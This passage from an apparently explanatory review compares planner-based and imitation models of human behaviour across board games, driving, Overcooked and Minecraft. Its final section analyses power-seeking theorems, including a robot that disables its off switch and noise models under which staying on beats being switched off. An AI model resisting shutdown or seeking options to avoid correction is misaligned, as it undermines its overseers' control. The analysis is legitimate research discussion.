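In the same study, another 314 people watched recordings of these games, which stopped before a move, and estimated where the player should go next. The shallow planner came closest to their answers, and the deeper planner was further from them than random play. One reason is that the deeper planner often puts most of its probability on a strong move that a novice wouldn't see. Another is that when its search finds a certain loss, it rates every move as equally bad and spreads its probability over the board, while a person in the same position still prefers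 some moves. In these games, one shallow planner describes both the players and the people watching them, as the simulation view would predict. Observers could also produce this result by using a theory of how novices play.

### Five to seven imagined games

Collins and colleagues also asked people to judge games before anyone had played them. For each game, participants estimated how likely a draw was, and how likely the first player was to win if there was no draw. These estimates give the first player's expected payoff, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In the model, a person answers by imagining a few complete games between two shallow players and averaging the results.

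This model explained 81% of the variation in the average judgments of 238 people, while the Expert Gamer explained 65% and random play 47%. No model could have done much better, since the judgments of one half of the participants predicted only 82% of the variation in those of the other half.

Collins and colleagues estimated how many games each person imagined from how much people's answers varied. Suppose a game is perfectly balanced and never ends in a draw. Somebody who imagines it once will conclude that the payoff is either 1 or −1, so answers will differ widely between people. If everybody imagines six games, their averages will have a standard deviation of about 0.41, and with 100 games it will be 0.1. Between five and seven games per person best matched the real spread of answers.

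This estimate is indirect. It assumes that each imagined game is independent of the others and runs to the end, although allowing people to stop early gave a similar number. It also assumes that people disagree because they imagined different games, when they may instead have different ideas about what reasonable play looks like. The estimate does not measure how many moves ahead people look. In the model, each imagined game can last for many moves, but the players in it never look more than one move ahead.

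### Planning deeper when it pays

People sometimes plan more than this. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* takes its five-move figure from work by van Opheusden and colleagues on experienced players of one version of four-in-a-row. According to *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games* (2024), a search averaging 636 rounds modelled the expert players well. In each round, the search selects a promising position, adds positions that could follow from it, and updates the value of the moves that lead there. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* reports that a cognitive model of planning describes people's choices in four-in-a-row well, in the laboratory and online.

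Even 636 rounds are very few compared with the number of possible move sequences. An empty board of 36 squares allows about 45 million sequences of five moves. A player can look five moves ahead only by ignoring nearly all of them, so looking that far ahead depends on knowing which moves are worth considering. Novices presumably lack much of that knowledge.

The figures for chess are similar. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) cites classical studies in which top players looked 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average, and at most about seven to nine. It also cites a study in which grandmasters averaged 13.8 moves, so the measurements depend a good deal on the method.

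Eluchans and colleagues tested whether people adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. Players had a minute per puzzle to trace a path on a phone screen through all the "gems" on a grid without visiting any point twice. They could solve some puzzles by always going to the nearest gem. In others, this led to a dead end, and they had to think two to eight gems ahead. The researchers analysed 65 people who had tried at least 80 of the 90 puzzles. They compared each person's path, up to the first time the person turned back, with the paths of eight planners that looked one to eight gems ahead. At each level of difficulty, the planner that best matched people had the smallest depth that could solve the puzzles.

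Some of this match comes from how the researchers sorted the puzzles. A planner that looks four gems ahead never solves a puzzle in the depth-five group, so anyone who solves one at the first attempt can't resemble it. The comparison also used the number of gems people collected before turning back, which measures how far a plan succeeded, not what the person considered. Someone might see a good route in the overall pattern of the grid without working through it gem by gem. Still, the result makes it unlikely that human planning always stops after one step. These puzzles had no opponent, the whole grid was visible, and a faster solution earned more points, so looking ahead was easier and more rewarding than in an unfamiliar game against another person.

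A single planning depth for everyone would therefore be a poor assumption. A model of a beginner's first game should search about one move ahead, while a model of an expert needs a deeper but very selective search. When modelling someone's walk to work, the right depth probably depends on whether the person is repeating a familiar route or has just found it closed.

### A better planner can be a worse model of a person

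If people plan only a little, improving the planner in a model of them may make the model's predictions worse. Some evidence of this comes from language models. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave several language models the same 121 games and asked each one 20 times for each game's expected result. For 78 of the games, the researchers could also estimate the result of optimal play.

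The figure for each player or model below is the share of the variation in those optimal results that its average answers explained.

| Source of the answers | Match with optimal play (R²) |
|---|---|
| People | 0.62 |
| Intuitive Gamer | 0.69 |
| Expert Gamer | 0.87 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.50 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 0.82 |

From o1 to o3, the models' answers came closer to both optimal play and people's judgments. From o3 to GPT-5, they came closer still to optimal play but moved away from people's judgments. Models that answered without any intermediate reasoning were also further from people's judgments than o3 was. Improving a model's reasoning seems to bring its answers closer to people's judgments until it reasons roughly as well as people do, and to move them further away after that.

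In one of the games, played on a five-by-five board, three in a row wins, but the first player can win only on a diagonal. People thought this was nearly balanced, with an average payoff of 0.12 for the first player. GPT-5's average estimate was −0.63 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.00 at its highest. With more reasoning, its prediction changed from a loss for the first player to a certain win, and neither estimate was close to the human one.

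Part of the difference could come from the wording of the question, which was about two players who play "reasonably". A strong reasoner may take this to mean optimal play. When the researchers asked about optimal play instead, o3's answers were about as close to the optimal results as GPT-5's, so o3 had apparently been allowing for human limits before. GPT-5 did less well at the reverse, giving answers like a novice's. These are judgments about whole games by two models from 2025, so they don't show how well current models predict individual moves. But they show that a model's skill at a task can differ from its skill at predicting people who do it.

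### The options that an observer considers

A planner also needs a list of possible actions. The rules of a maze or board game provide one, but everyday life does not. This matters because what an action reveals about a person depends on what else they could have done.

*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who buy one burrito from a food truck and take turns biting into it. Most people would guess that they are close. But if the truck has run out of food, or they have no more money, sharing may just be the only way for both to eat.

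Suppose, for illustration, that the food is worth 3 points, fetching a knife to divide it subtracts 1, and going without is worth 0. Close friends lose nothing by biting from the same burrito, but colleagues lose 3 points to embarrassment. With β = 1, close friends share bites with a probability of about 0.71 and colleagues with a probability of about 0.11. If the two relationships were equally likely beforehand, seeing shared bites raises the probability of close friends to 0.87. Without a knife, the probabilities of sharing bites become 0.95 and 0.5, and the same observation raises the probability of close friends only to 0.66. The evidence is much weaker because an option that nobody took was removed, even though the action, the goal and the planner are unchanged.

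Chen and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning in six experiments with 1,554 people, who read short stories about pairs sharing food, space or private information. Some stories made the less intimate option harder, for example by putting the nearest knife at another food truck, though none removed an option outright. People then took shared bites as weaker evidence of closeness, as the model predicted, and they did the same when the pair badly wanted the food. The model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at about 0.99 in each of the three pairs of experiments. These correlations compare averages over many stories and readers, which removes most individual differences. A version of the model that left out embarrassment couldn't infer relationships from actions at all.

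A language model proposed a few alternatives to each action and rated how much effort and intimacy they involved. The planner compared only these options. Chen and colleagues argue that a short list makes it more plausible that people do inverse planning, because reasoning about every possible action would take far too much work. They take no position on how people form their lists, and the experiments didn't measure how long the lists are. A modeller who wants to predict people outside a game has to supply the options somehow, and an observer who leaves out an important one will misread the person's goal.

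### What kind of planner the evidence supports

The evidence best supports modelling people in unfamiliar situations as planners that look about one step ahead, consider what helps their own goal and hinders an opponent's, and often choose something other than their best option. Experience and easier problems justify a deeper search, provided it remains selective. The case for limiting the planner to a short list of options is weaker, and rests mainly on how much work a longer list would take and how few positions a search needs to examine to match expert players.

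This is very different from the kind of planner that causes most of the worry. AlphaGo found its 37th move through a search that no person could carry out, and a model that looks one move ahead would have little chance of finding it. But people's planning limits only help if the model includes them. The Boltzmann-rational models of the walk to work, for example, evaluate every route to the end, so a low β makes their choices less consistent but doesn't reduce how far ahead they look. They can still favour a route that a person would never have thought of.

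A good fit also does not prove that anything like planning happens in people's heads. In the tests on real moves, Collins and colleagues compared their shallow planner with a deeper planner and with random play. A model without a planner might have predicted the same moves as well or better, and some everyday behaviour may follow a script more than a plan.

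## Do planner-based models predict people as well as imitators do?

To compare the two kinds of model, researchers have to test both on the same task. The usual score is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each action the person took, averaged over all those actions. Lower scores are better. A model that gives every real action a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, and one that gives each a probability of 0.01 scores 4.6. A model can ruin its score by giving nearly all the probability to actions the person doesn't take, and planners often do this because they treat good choices as much more likely than bad ones.

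### No better than guessing

Laidlaw and Dragan made the comparison in the cooking game Overcooked. They used recordings of pairs of people playing in three kitchen layouts, which Carroll and colleagues had collected for a study of AI partners. An episode lasts about three minutes, or 1,200 steps, and at each step a player moves in one of four directions, interacts with something, or stays put. The models had to predict each action from the current state and everything earlier in the episode.

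The behaviour-cloned model learned from a separate set of recordings. The Boltzmann-rational model used no recordings, but it had the game's real reward function, so it didn't have to infer the players' goals. In all three kitchens, its predictions were no better than random. A planner trained to play as well as possible with a copy of itself did no better.

Part of the explanation is that the players stood still for most of their steps, which a planner optimised to deliver soup quickly has little reason to do. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those steps out, the Boltzmann-rational model did better, though still worse than behaviour cloning.

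The rest of the explanation is mathematical. The probabilities that the model gives to whole trajectories are exactly those of a single noisy policy acting one step at a time. To predict the next action, one divides the probability of the trajectory that includes it by the probability of the trajectory so far. The earlier steps contribute the same factors to both, so they cancel:

P(next action | everything so far) = P(next action | current state)

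The Boltzmann-rational model can use a person's past actions to infer an unknown goal, as in inverse planning, but once the goal is known, those actions no longer affect its predictions. Suppose we know the walker is going to the office and has taken route A four mornings in a row. A neighbour would expect A again on the fifth. The model at β = 1 still gives B a probability of 0.72 and A only 0.27, and it would give the same probabilities after 400 mornings.

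Changing β doesn't solve this. With a lower β, the model predicts more departures from the best route, but not the particular one this walker makes every day. Laidlaw and Dragan used β = 10, roughly the noisiest setting at which the model still earned a worthwhile reward. Fitting β to the recordings might have improved the predictions, but no value would let the model learn a player's habits.

### Noise on whole policies

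Laidlaw and Dragan's solution is to assume that a person settles on a policy and then sticks to it:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

This model is called the Boltzmann policy distribution. Good policies are more probable than bad ones, as before, but now each action is evidence about which policy the person has. The model updates the probabilities of the policies by Bayes' rule and averages their predictions.

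For example, suppose the walker has one of three habits, each of which is to take a favourite route on 90% of mornings and each of the other two on 5%. With the route values from earlier, the average reward per morning is 9.75 for someone who favours B, 8.90 for A and 6.35 for C. If we use those averages as the total reward and set β = 1, the formula gives the three habits probabilities of about 0.68, 0.29 and 0.02, in that order. The table shows how the predicted probability of route A changes as the walker keeps taking it.

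| Mornings on route A so far | Boltzmann-rational model | Boltzmann policy distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.90 |

One morning is enough to change the prediction, because somebody who favours B would rarely be on A.

A real game has far too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan trained two neural networks without recordings of people. The first receives the state of the game and 1,000 random numbers, and each set of numbers produces a different policy. Its training favoured policies that earned a high reward and differed from one another. The researchers then sampled 50,000 policies, played an episode with each, and trained the second network on these episodes to predict the next action from the earlier ones.

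In all three kitchens, the resulting model predicted people nearly as well as behaviour cloning did, even though its only human data came from earlier in the same three-minute episode. When a player kept making the same inefficient move at the same spot, the model learned to predict it, while the Boltzmann-rational model kept predicting a different move.

This result looks a little better than it is because it includes steps where people stood still. Laidlaw and Dragan also tried a version that had no information about the reward and started from random policies. It scored about as well as behaviour cloning, largely because it always predicted that people would stay put. When those steps were excluded, its predictions were poor, but the Boltzmann policy distribution still did well, with a cross-entropy similar to that of behaviour cloning and a slightly lower accuracy. They also tested an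 imitator that started from scratch and learned only from the current episode, and it generally did worse than either. So with only a few minutes of data, information about the goal helps a great deal.

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial players to cooperate with each model of a person, then paired them with a behaviour-cloned stand-in for a human player. The players trained with the policy distribution consistently did better than those trained with the Boltzmann-rational model. Giving the players a memory of their partner's past actions made surprisingly little difference, but this may be only because players with a memory are harder to train.

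### A better planner and ten million games

The Boltzmann-rational model accounts for few human limits, so it is easy for an imitator to beat. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* compared imitators with a planner that accounts for more of them. This planner plays four-in-a-row, searches only promising lines of play and sometimes overlooks a feature of the board at random. Researchers had already refined it extensively after earlier experiments. The imitators were neural networks that learned to predict a move from the board position alone. The data came from a mobile app on which about 1.2 million people played 10.9 million games against a computer opponent.

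The best network predicted the exact move 41.7% of the time, with a cross-entropy of 1.87 per move. The planner's cross-entropy was 0.30 higher, so on average (a geometric mean) the network gave the real move about 1.35 times the probability that the planner did. The researchers had fitted the planner to the same training games, so it did worse because it lacked regularities that nobody had thought to include, not because it lacked data.

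They then improved the planner by studying positions where the network was right and the planner was wrong. Their changes accounted for people's preferences in the opening, the moves people tend to overlook, and how people weigh defence. A version with the new defensive weighting closed about a tenth of the gap. Neither model could adapt to an individual, since both predicted the same moves for everyone in a given position.

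This gap is real but fairly small, given that it took ten million recorded games to find, and few tasks have that much data. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a similar result from a smaller dataset on gambling. A network trained on about 13,000 risky-choice problems captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed.

### Merging in front of a simulated driver

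The driving study by Swamy and colleagues is more favourable to planners, but it measured how much reward the robot car earned using each model, not how accurate the predictions were. Its "human" driver was also simulated. This driver planned five steps ahead and was rewarded for making progress and penalised for things like getting close to another car or leaving the road. At first it matched the planner-based model's assumptions exactly, including the unrealistic one that the driver knows what the robot is about to do.

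The robot starts in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Trucks block the middle and right lanes ahead, and the human driver is behind the robot, in the middle or left lane. The best manoeuvre is to move into the left lane in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. The robot makes less progress if it lets the human pass first.

Both models were first trained on recordings of the human driving with no other cars around. The planner-based model included a penalty for getting close to another car, so it predicted that the human would slow down, and the robot merged in front straight away. The neural network had no examples of the human reacting to another car and predicted almost no reaction, so the robot waited.

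More data did not necessarily help the network. Swamy and colleagues first gave it recordings of the human near a car that drove at a constant speed, but the human reacted only mildly in these, and the robot still waited. They then collected new data while the robot drove using the network's predictions. This failed too, because the robot never tried to merge, so the new data contained no examples of the human making room. The network matched the planner-based model only when they added recordings from a robot that already drove optimally, and even then it needed about ten times as much data.

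They then changed the simulated human so that the planner-based model was wrong about it. One version had blind spots, one planned only a single step ahead, one panicked when another car came close, and one was aggressive and wanted to stay in front of the robot. With little data, the robot still generally did better with the planner-based model. With enough data, it did as well with the network in most cases, but never better.

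The robot earned more reward with the planner-based model than with the network partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. The model predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down more than it really did, and the robot planned only a short way ahead. Merging in front of the aggressive driver was a bad move over that short distance but paid off over the whole drive, and the robot merged because the prediction was wrong. Swamy and colleagues warn that the two errors might make each other worse in a different environment. They also expect networks to outperform planner-based models eventually, given enough data of the right kind. Success here was measured by the robot's reward function, and a real driver who did not intend to slow down might object to the merge.

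The planner-based model also transferred better. Swamy and colleagues trained both models on the original human, then tested the robot with altered versions of that human. When the altered human was slower, more aggressive or had blind spots, the robot did better with the planner-based model. Both models worked adequately for two other versions because these behaved so much like the original.

More recent work supports the distinction between accurate and useful predictions. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) trained robots to drive on a highway and to receive an object from a person, using various models of people, some with hand-written rules and some learned from recordings. Models that resembled real behaviour more closely did not consistently produce better robots. In some cases, a robot did better when the distribution of behaviour in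 training differed from that in the test. A robot's success is therefore weak evidence that its model of people is accurate.

### People following scripts

An observer doesn't need to know where someone is headed to predict that they will wait at a crossing for the green light and then go. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes modelling such behaviour as a short computer program. Its method, ROTE, shows a language model what someone has done so far and asks it to write programs, usually about 30, that would behave the same way. It then uses Bayes' rule to weight the programs by how well they fit the observed actions, allowing for occasional slips, and combines their predictions for the next action.

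They tested ROTE mainly in a small grid world where a character can walk around and move coloured blocks. For the first test, they wrote ten programs to control the character, such as one that patrols the walls and one that carries a green block to a corner. For the second, ten people acted out their own interpretation of the same ten behaviours, without seeing the code. ROTE predicted both the programs and the people significantly better than a behaviour-cloned network did. The table gives the share of correct predictions several steps ahead for ROTE and two other methods, using each method's best result across three language models. Random guessing among the six actions would score about 0.17.

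| Method | Scripted characters | People acting out the scripts |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Asking a language model directly | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Inverse planning (AutoToM) | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The scripted characters obviously suit ROTE, which looks for short programs. Less obviously, the human data favour it too, because the researchers had asked these people to follow scripts. The human results show that ROTE can cope when people follow scripts sloppily, but not how often people follow scripts in ordinary life.

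The comparison with inverse planning is even weaker. AutoToM uses a language model to propose goals and beliefs, then works out which best explain the actions. With two of the three language models, it never made a correct prediction in these tests, and with the third it did no better than chance at predicting people. A planner built for this grid world might have done much better.

Another 25 people watched the recordings and predicted what the person would do next. On average, ROTE predicted the next action about as well as they did, but the results differed by task. ROTE was better at predicting repetitive behaviour, such as moving up when possible and otherwise down. The human predictors were much better at predicting someone who was moving all the pink blocks to a corner, which is the kind of behaviour that a goal explains best. They had the advantage of seeing three extra examples of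 each character's behaviour, but that wouldn't explain why they did better than ROTE on some tasks and worse on others.

Scripts can also transfer to new places, which is usually an advantage of planners. A script like "follow the wall", for example, works in any room. After watching a scripted character for 20 steps, ROTE could predict its behaviour in a different layout better than the other methods could, without writing new programs. But this approach had limits in a household simulator where language-model agents did chores and could see only part of the home. Forcing the programs to follow a rigid sequence of states made the predictions much worse, and Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may be better in such settings.

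The distinction between a script and a plan isn't sharp, since three of the ten hand-written programs used a search algorithm to find the shortest path to a block or a corner.

### Search on top of imitation

If people combine habits with planning, a model of them could too. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) compared eight models of people building houses in a version of Minecraft, as part of a project to train an assistant that helps with the building. Only the builder sees a blueprint of the house. At each step a player can move, place a block or break one. This gives more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment.

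Two of the models learned to build the house as efficiently as possible. One used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with settings that approximate Boltzmann rationality. The other used AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with tree search. Three more were trained by behaviour cloning on 18 recorded sessions with five people, who built alone in half of the sessions and with a human assistant in the rest. These imitators had access to the blueprint, as the people did, but were not given the goal of completing it. The last three added tree search to the imitators with piKL, an algorithm that looks for rewarding actions while staying close to the imitator's predictions.

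The table shows one model of each kind, with the last two trained on all 18 sessions. The cross-entropy is for people building alone, and the other columns show how much of the house each model had completed when it built alone.

| Model | Cross-entropy | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
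| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Search plus cloning | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

PPO and AlphaZero build very well but predict people's actions very badly. PPO's cross-entropy of 12.23 means that it typically gave the person's real action a probability of about one in 200,000. Spreading the probability evenly over all 20,000 or so actions, including the impossible ones, would have given a better score of about 10. AlphaZero did better than PPO, at about one in 940, but the imitator typically gave the real action a probability of 15%.

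The imitator had the best cross-entropy but built much more slowly than people do. This is possible because cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts one action at a time, in situations that people actually reached. When the imitator builds by itself, it acts on its own predictions, so its small mistakes compound. Search helps because it can find a useful next block from any position. Adding search made single-action predictions slightly worse but brought building speed close to that of people.

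The close match in speed is partly a result of tuning. One setting determines how far the search can depart from the imitator. With more freedom, the model completed 82% of the house in ten minutes, but its cross-entropy rose to 2.28. With less, its cross-entropy fell to 1.91, but it completed only 65%. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the setting in between partly because it matched human speed. At all of these settings, the model still predicted people much better than the two pure planners did.

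The researchers then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight as simulated builders. The assistants trained with the combined models did best overall, and those trained with the pure planners did worst. In a study with 16 real people, an assistant trained with the combined model in the table reduced the number of building actions people needed. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation. But they didn't try assistants trained with the other models of builders, so the study can't show how much this choice of model mattered to them.

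### When a planner is worth including

The network predicted people better at four-in-a-row, where there was plenty of data and new situations resembled the recorded ones. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) says these conditions favour imitation. The simulated merge was unlike the recordings, and collecting more recordings of the same kind didn't help. A planner can make up for missing data by working out what a person would do to reach a goal in an unrecorded situation.

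But predicting people with a planner requires knowing their goal. The Overcooked players wanted to deliver soup, and the Minecraft builders had a blueprint. Even the wrong models in the driving study began with a sensible list of things drivers care about. Goals are this clear in few everyday situations, so these experiments probably overstate how well planner-based models would predict people elsewhere.

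Knowing the goal is also not enough when people depart from the best plan in consistent ways, such as pausing, sticking to a familiar route, or repeatedly overlooking the same kind of move. AlphaZero's results in Minecraft show that a more powerful planner doesn't predict these departures any better. A model has to learn them from the person or from other people, although it may not need much data. Laidlaw and Dragan's model learned from a few minutes of data, and the Minecraft imitators learned from 18 sessions.

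Another way to combine planners and imitators is to switch between them. *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (Sun, Jia and Dragan, 2021) studied this for driving. It found that planning gives "decent-but-not-great" predictions that remain fairly stable in unfamiliar situations, while learned predictors capture finer details but fail in those situations. A system could use the learned predictor in ordinary traffic and the planner for everything else, but it is hard to recognize when a situation is unfamiliar. Some promising methods, such as checking whether several networks agree, may be unreliable. A simple classifier that looks for telltale faults in the predicted paths did surprisingly well.

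An arrangement like this relies on the planner exactly where there are few recordings to check it against. The planner's mistakes there may also differ in kind from an imitator's. In Minecraft, the imitator built too slowly, while the pure planners completed about 80% of a house in the time that people took to complete a quarter. A machine that carries out such a prediction may be far more effective than the person it is supposed to resemble.

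## Does a noisy planner still favour keeping options open?

The robot in the coffee example disabled its off switch because a perfect planner takes any advantage, however small. Planner-based models of people are noisy, but in general the noise doesn't weaken instrumental goals like avoiding shutdown. One common way of adding noise even creates a preference for keeping options open when the goal gives no reason for it.

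### Six goals for Pac-Man

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use an example from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up at a cherry or an apple. The set of outcomes on the left, A, contains only the ghost, and the set on the right, B, contains the two fruits.

Instead of using the game's usual score, we can assign 10, 5 and 0 points to the three outcomes. There are six ways to do this, and each is a different goal. The table shows the probability that Pac-Man survives under each goal, for a perfect planner and for a Boltzmann-rational one that applies its noise to whole outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli set the noise by a temperature, which is 1/β, so their temperature of 1 means β = 1.

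| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Perfect planner | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | almost 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | almost 1 |

Both planners favour survival under four of the six goals. With much more noise, survival becomes the more likely result under all six. At β = 0.05, Pac-Man survives with a probability of 0.58 even when the ghost is worth the most, because the two fruits together outweigh the ghost. At β = 0, he survives with a probability of 2/3 under every goal.

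### The counting argument

A way of making decisions is *retargetable* from A to B if some way of swapping values between outcomes turns every goal favouring A into a goal favouring B. In Pac-Man, swapping the values of the ghost and the cherry turns every goal favouring the ghost into one favouring a fruit, and so does swapping the ghost and the apple. Each of the two goals that favour the ghost therefore leads to two goals that favour a fruit. These four goals are all different, so at least twice as many goals favour a fruit as favour the ghost.

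Turner and Tadepalli's theorem generalizes this. If there are n such swaps, and they never produce the same goal twice, then at least n times as many of the permuted goals favour B as favour A. If going right led to 500 possible endings instead of two, the ratio would be at least 500.

The proof doesn't require the agent to choose well. The result holds for any method that chooses outcomes only by their value, such as picking at random among those above some threshold or taking the best of a few drawn at random. It even holds for an agent that seeks the lowest value, since this is the same as seeking the highest with every value reversed. It fails for an agent that heads for the ghost whatever the goal. Turner had earlier helped to prove a similar result for perfect planners only. On his website, turntrout, he later described retargetability as the key mechanism behind that earlier result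 and called the focus on optimal policies misleading.

However, retargeting requires some competence. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game with far more possible screens outside the first room than inside it. If the goal depends on which screen is showing after 1,000 steps, a perfect planner will leave the room under most goals. But DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explored too poorly to find the way out, so changing its goal could not have made it leave.

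The same limit should apply to the one-move-ahead planner that best predicted novices in new board games, since it cannot favour a move because of the options that move opens ten moves later. Models that evaluate every route to the end don't have this protection.

### Nine outcomes against one

Noise can also favour larger sets of outcomes when the goal is fixed and known. Suppose one action leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice of nine, and all ten outcomes are worth v. If the noise is on whole trajectories, the probability of the second action is

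9 × exp(βv) ÷ (exp(βv) + 9 × exp(βv)) = 9/10

The exponentials cancel, so the answer is the same at every β. For the two actions to be equally likely, the single outcome must be worth ln 9 ÷ β more than each of the others, which is about 2.2 points at β = 1 and 0.22 at β = 10.

If the noise is on single actions, each action is scored by the best outcome it can lead to. Both actions usually have the same score, v, so each is chosen with probability 1/2. Adding more outcomes to the second action makes no difference unless one of them is better than the rest. In models where later choices are also noisy, a larger set of outcomes can lower an action's score, because it gives the planner more ways to end up with a poor outcome by mistake.

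*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves that when a perfect planner with a randomly drawn goal chooses between two situations, and one offers everything the other does and more, the planner is more likely to choose that one, because the extra outcomes may include something better. If they don't, the planner is indifferent, whereas a model with trajectory noise would still choose the larger set nine times out of ten.

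The effect grows with the length of the plan. Suppose a robot can let someone switch it off, or can stay on for ten more steps with three equally good actions at each step. Switching off gives one trajectory, while staying on gives 3^10, or 59,049. With trajectory noise at β = 1, switching off must earn about 11 points more than staying on to be equally likely, even though staying on has no value in itself under the goal. With less noise, at β = 10, it must earn 1.1 points more. The model therefore predicts that a noisier planner gives up more reward to keep its options open, which is a strange prediction about a tired or careless person.

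Action noise can have the opposite effect. Suppose four of the five actions available at the start of a game are fatal. At β = 0, a model with noise on single actions dies four times out of five. A model with noise on whole trajectories almost always survives if enough different futures follow the safe action. Turner and Tadepalli compare the two kinds of noise to turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

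Branches that come from chance should not count in the same way as branches the person can choose. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* notes that the exponential formula for trajectories is exact only when the result of each action is certain. When results are uncertain, Ziebart and colleagues also multiply each trajectory's weight by the probability of its chance events. If a nine-sided die picked among the nine outcomes, each would get a ninth of its usual weight, and the two actions would be equally likely. Applying the plain formula here would treat the result of the die roll as the person's choice.

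Some reinforcement learning algorithms build the same trade-off into a machine's objective by adding a bonus for keeping its actions random. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, constructed a small problem to show how this can go wrong. The machine first chooses between a good state and a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the possible actions earn 1 point and the rest lose 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1 point, so the range of tolerable actions is ten times as wide. When the bonus has the strength that corresponds to β = 1, this wider range gives the bad state an advantage of ln 10, or about 2.3 points, which outweighs the 2-point difference between the best results in the two states. SAC, an algorithm with this bonus, learned to choose the bad state, while PPO, used for comparison, learned to choose the good one.

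Zhang and colleagues think the same effect explains why SAC failed to learn to fly a realistically simulated quadrotor, a task that PPO learned. But it is misleading to call the effect power-seeking, because the machine gave up reward for a choice between actions that all have the same result in the bad state.

### How many options are there?

Any argument that counts outcomes depends on how they are divided up. Thorstad uses this to criticize an earlier power-seeking theorem for perfect planners, which treats shutdown as a single state. He imagines replacing that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the machine can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. If that prediction is good, building a Dreamland would be an easy way to make machines safe. If a sophisticated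 machine would instead treat all of Dreamland as roughly one outcome, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

This is a good objection to treating the number of states as evidence of what a machine will do, but it doesn't refute the mathematics. With trajectory noise, Dreamland would work. Splitting the single outcome in the earlier example into nine indistinguishable versions raises the probability of choosing it from 1/10 to 1/2.

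People don't seem to count this way. In an online experiment for *LESS is More*, participants chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% of those who took a good path went left. Another 37 people saw the same grid with two more paths on the right, similar to the one already there and just as long. The Boltzmann model predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, but it was 41%. People behaved as if the three paths on the right were about 1.3 paths.

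The paper's alternative model, LESS, gives a trajectory less weight when many others are similar to it. It predicted that the share would stay at 47.5%, and the result was statistically consistent with this. The experiment was small and involved a single, very simple choice, so it is better evidence against the Boltzmann prediction than for LESS in particular. LESS also requires the modeller to decide what makes two trajectories similar. It corrects only for similarity, so if the nine outcomes in the earlier example were all very different, LESS would still give the second action a probability of about 9/10.

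It is also unclear whether modellers should give up trajectory noise. It fit Ziebart and colleagues' taxi data slightly better than action noise when they compared the most likely routes, and the advantage was clearer when they compared probabilities. Trajectory noise gave a driver's real route about 2.9 times the probability that action noise did, on average (geometric mean). But they considered only reasonably good paths, partly to limit the number of loops. This restriction probably kept the counting effect small, and a model without the restriction might do much worse.

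### Do people like having options?

People do seem to value choice for its own sake. Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, had 58 people play a game with small payouts. In each round, a player could choose between two images or accept one selected by the computer. The better of the two images was always as likely to pay as the one the computer selected. Players chose for themselves in 64% of rounds.

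When all three images were equally good, people opted to choose 65% of the time, close to the two-thirds that trajectory noise predicts. But this agreement seems to be a coincidence. In another part of the experiment, the computer's image and one of the other two always paid, and the third never did. People who opted to choose picked the right image about 99% of the time. If β is high enough to match that accuracy, the image that never paid has almost no effect on the prediction. Trajectory noise then predicts that people would opt to choose only about half the time, but they did so in 66% of rounds.

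Munuera and colleagues also measured how much people valued choosing for themselves. In a second experiment with 36 people, the best image they could choose paid 75% of the time. The researchers estimated that people would, on average, be indifferent between choosing and letting the computer choose if the computer's image paid 88% of the time, or about 17% more often. People varied a good deal, and some disliked the risk of picking the worse image.

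In *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, Mistry and Liljeholm (2016) held the number of options constant and asked 24 students to choose between rooms that each had two slot machines. In some rooms the two machines produced coloured tokens with the same odds, and in others the odds differed. When the expected winnings were equal, students preferred rooms where the odds differed, so that their choice of machine affected which tokens they were likely to get. The winnings were imaginary, and it was sensible to want some control because the tokens' values sometimes changed after a student had chosen a room. Still, this preference is very different from SAC's preference for a wide range of actions that all have the same result.

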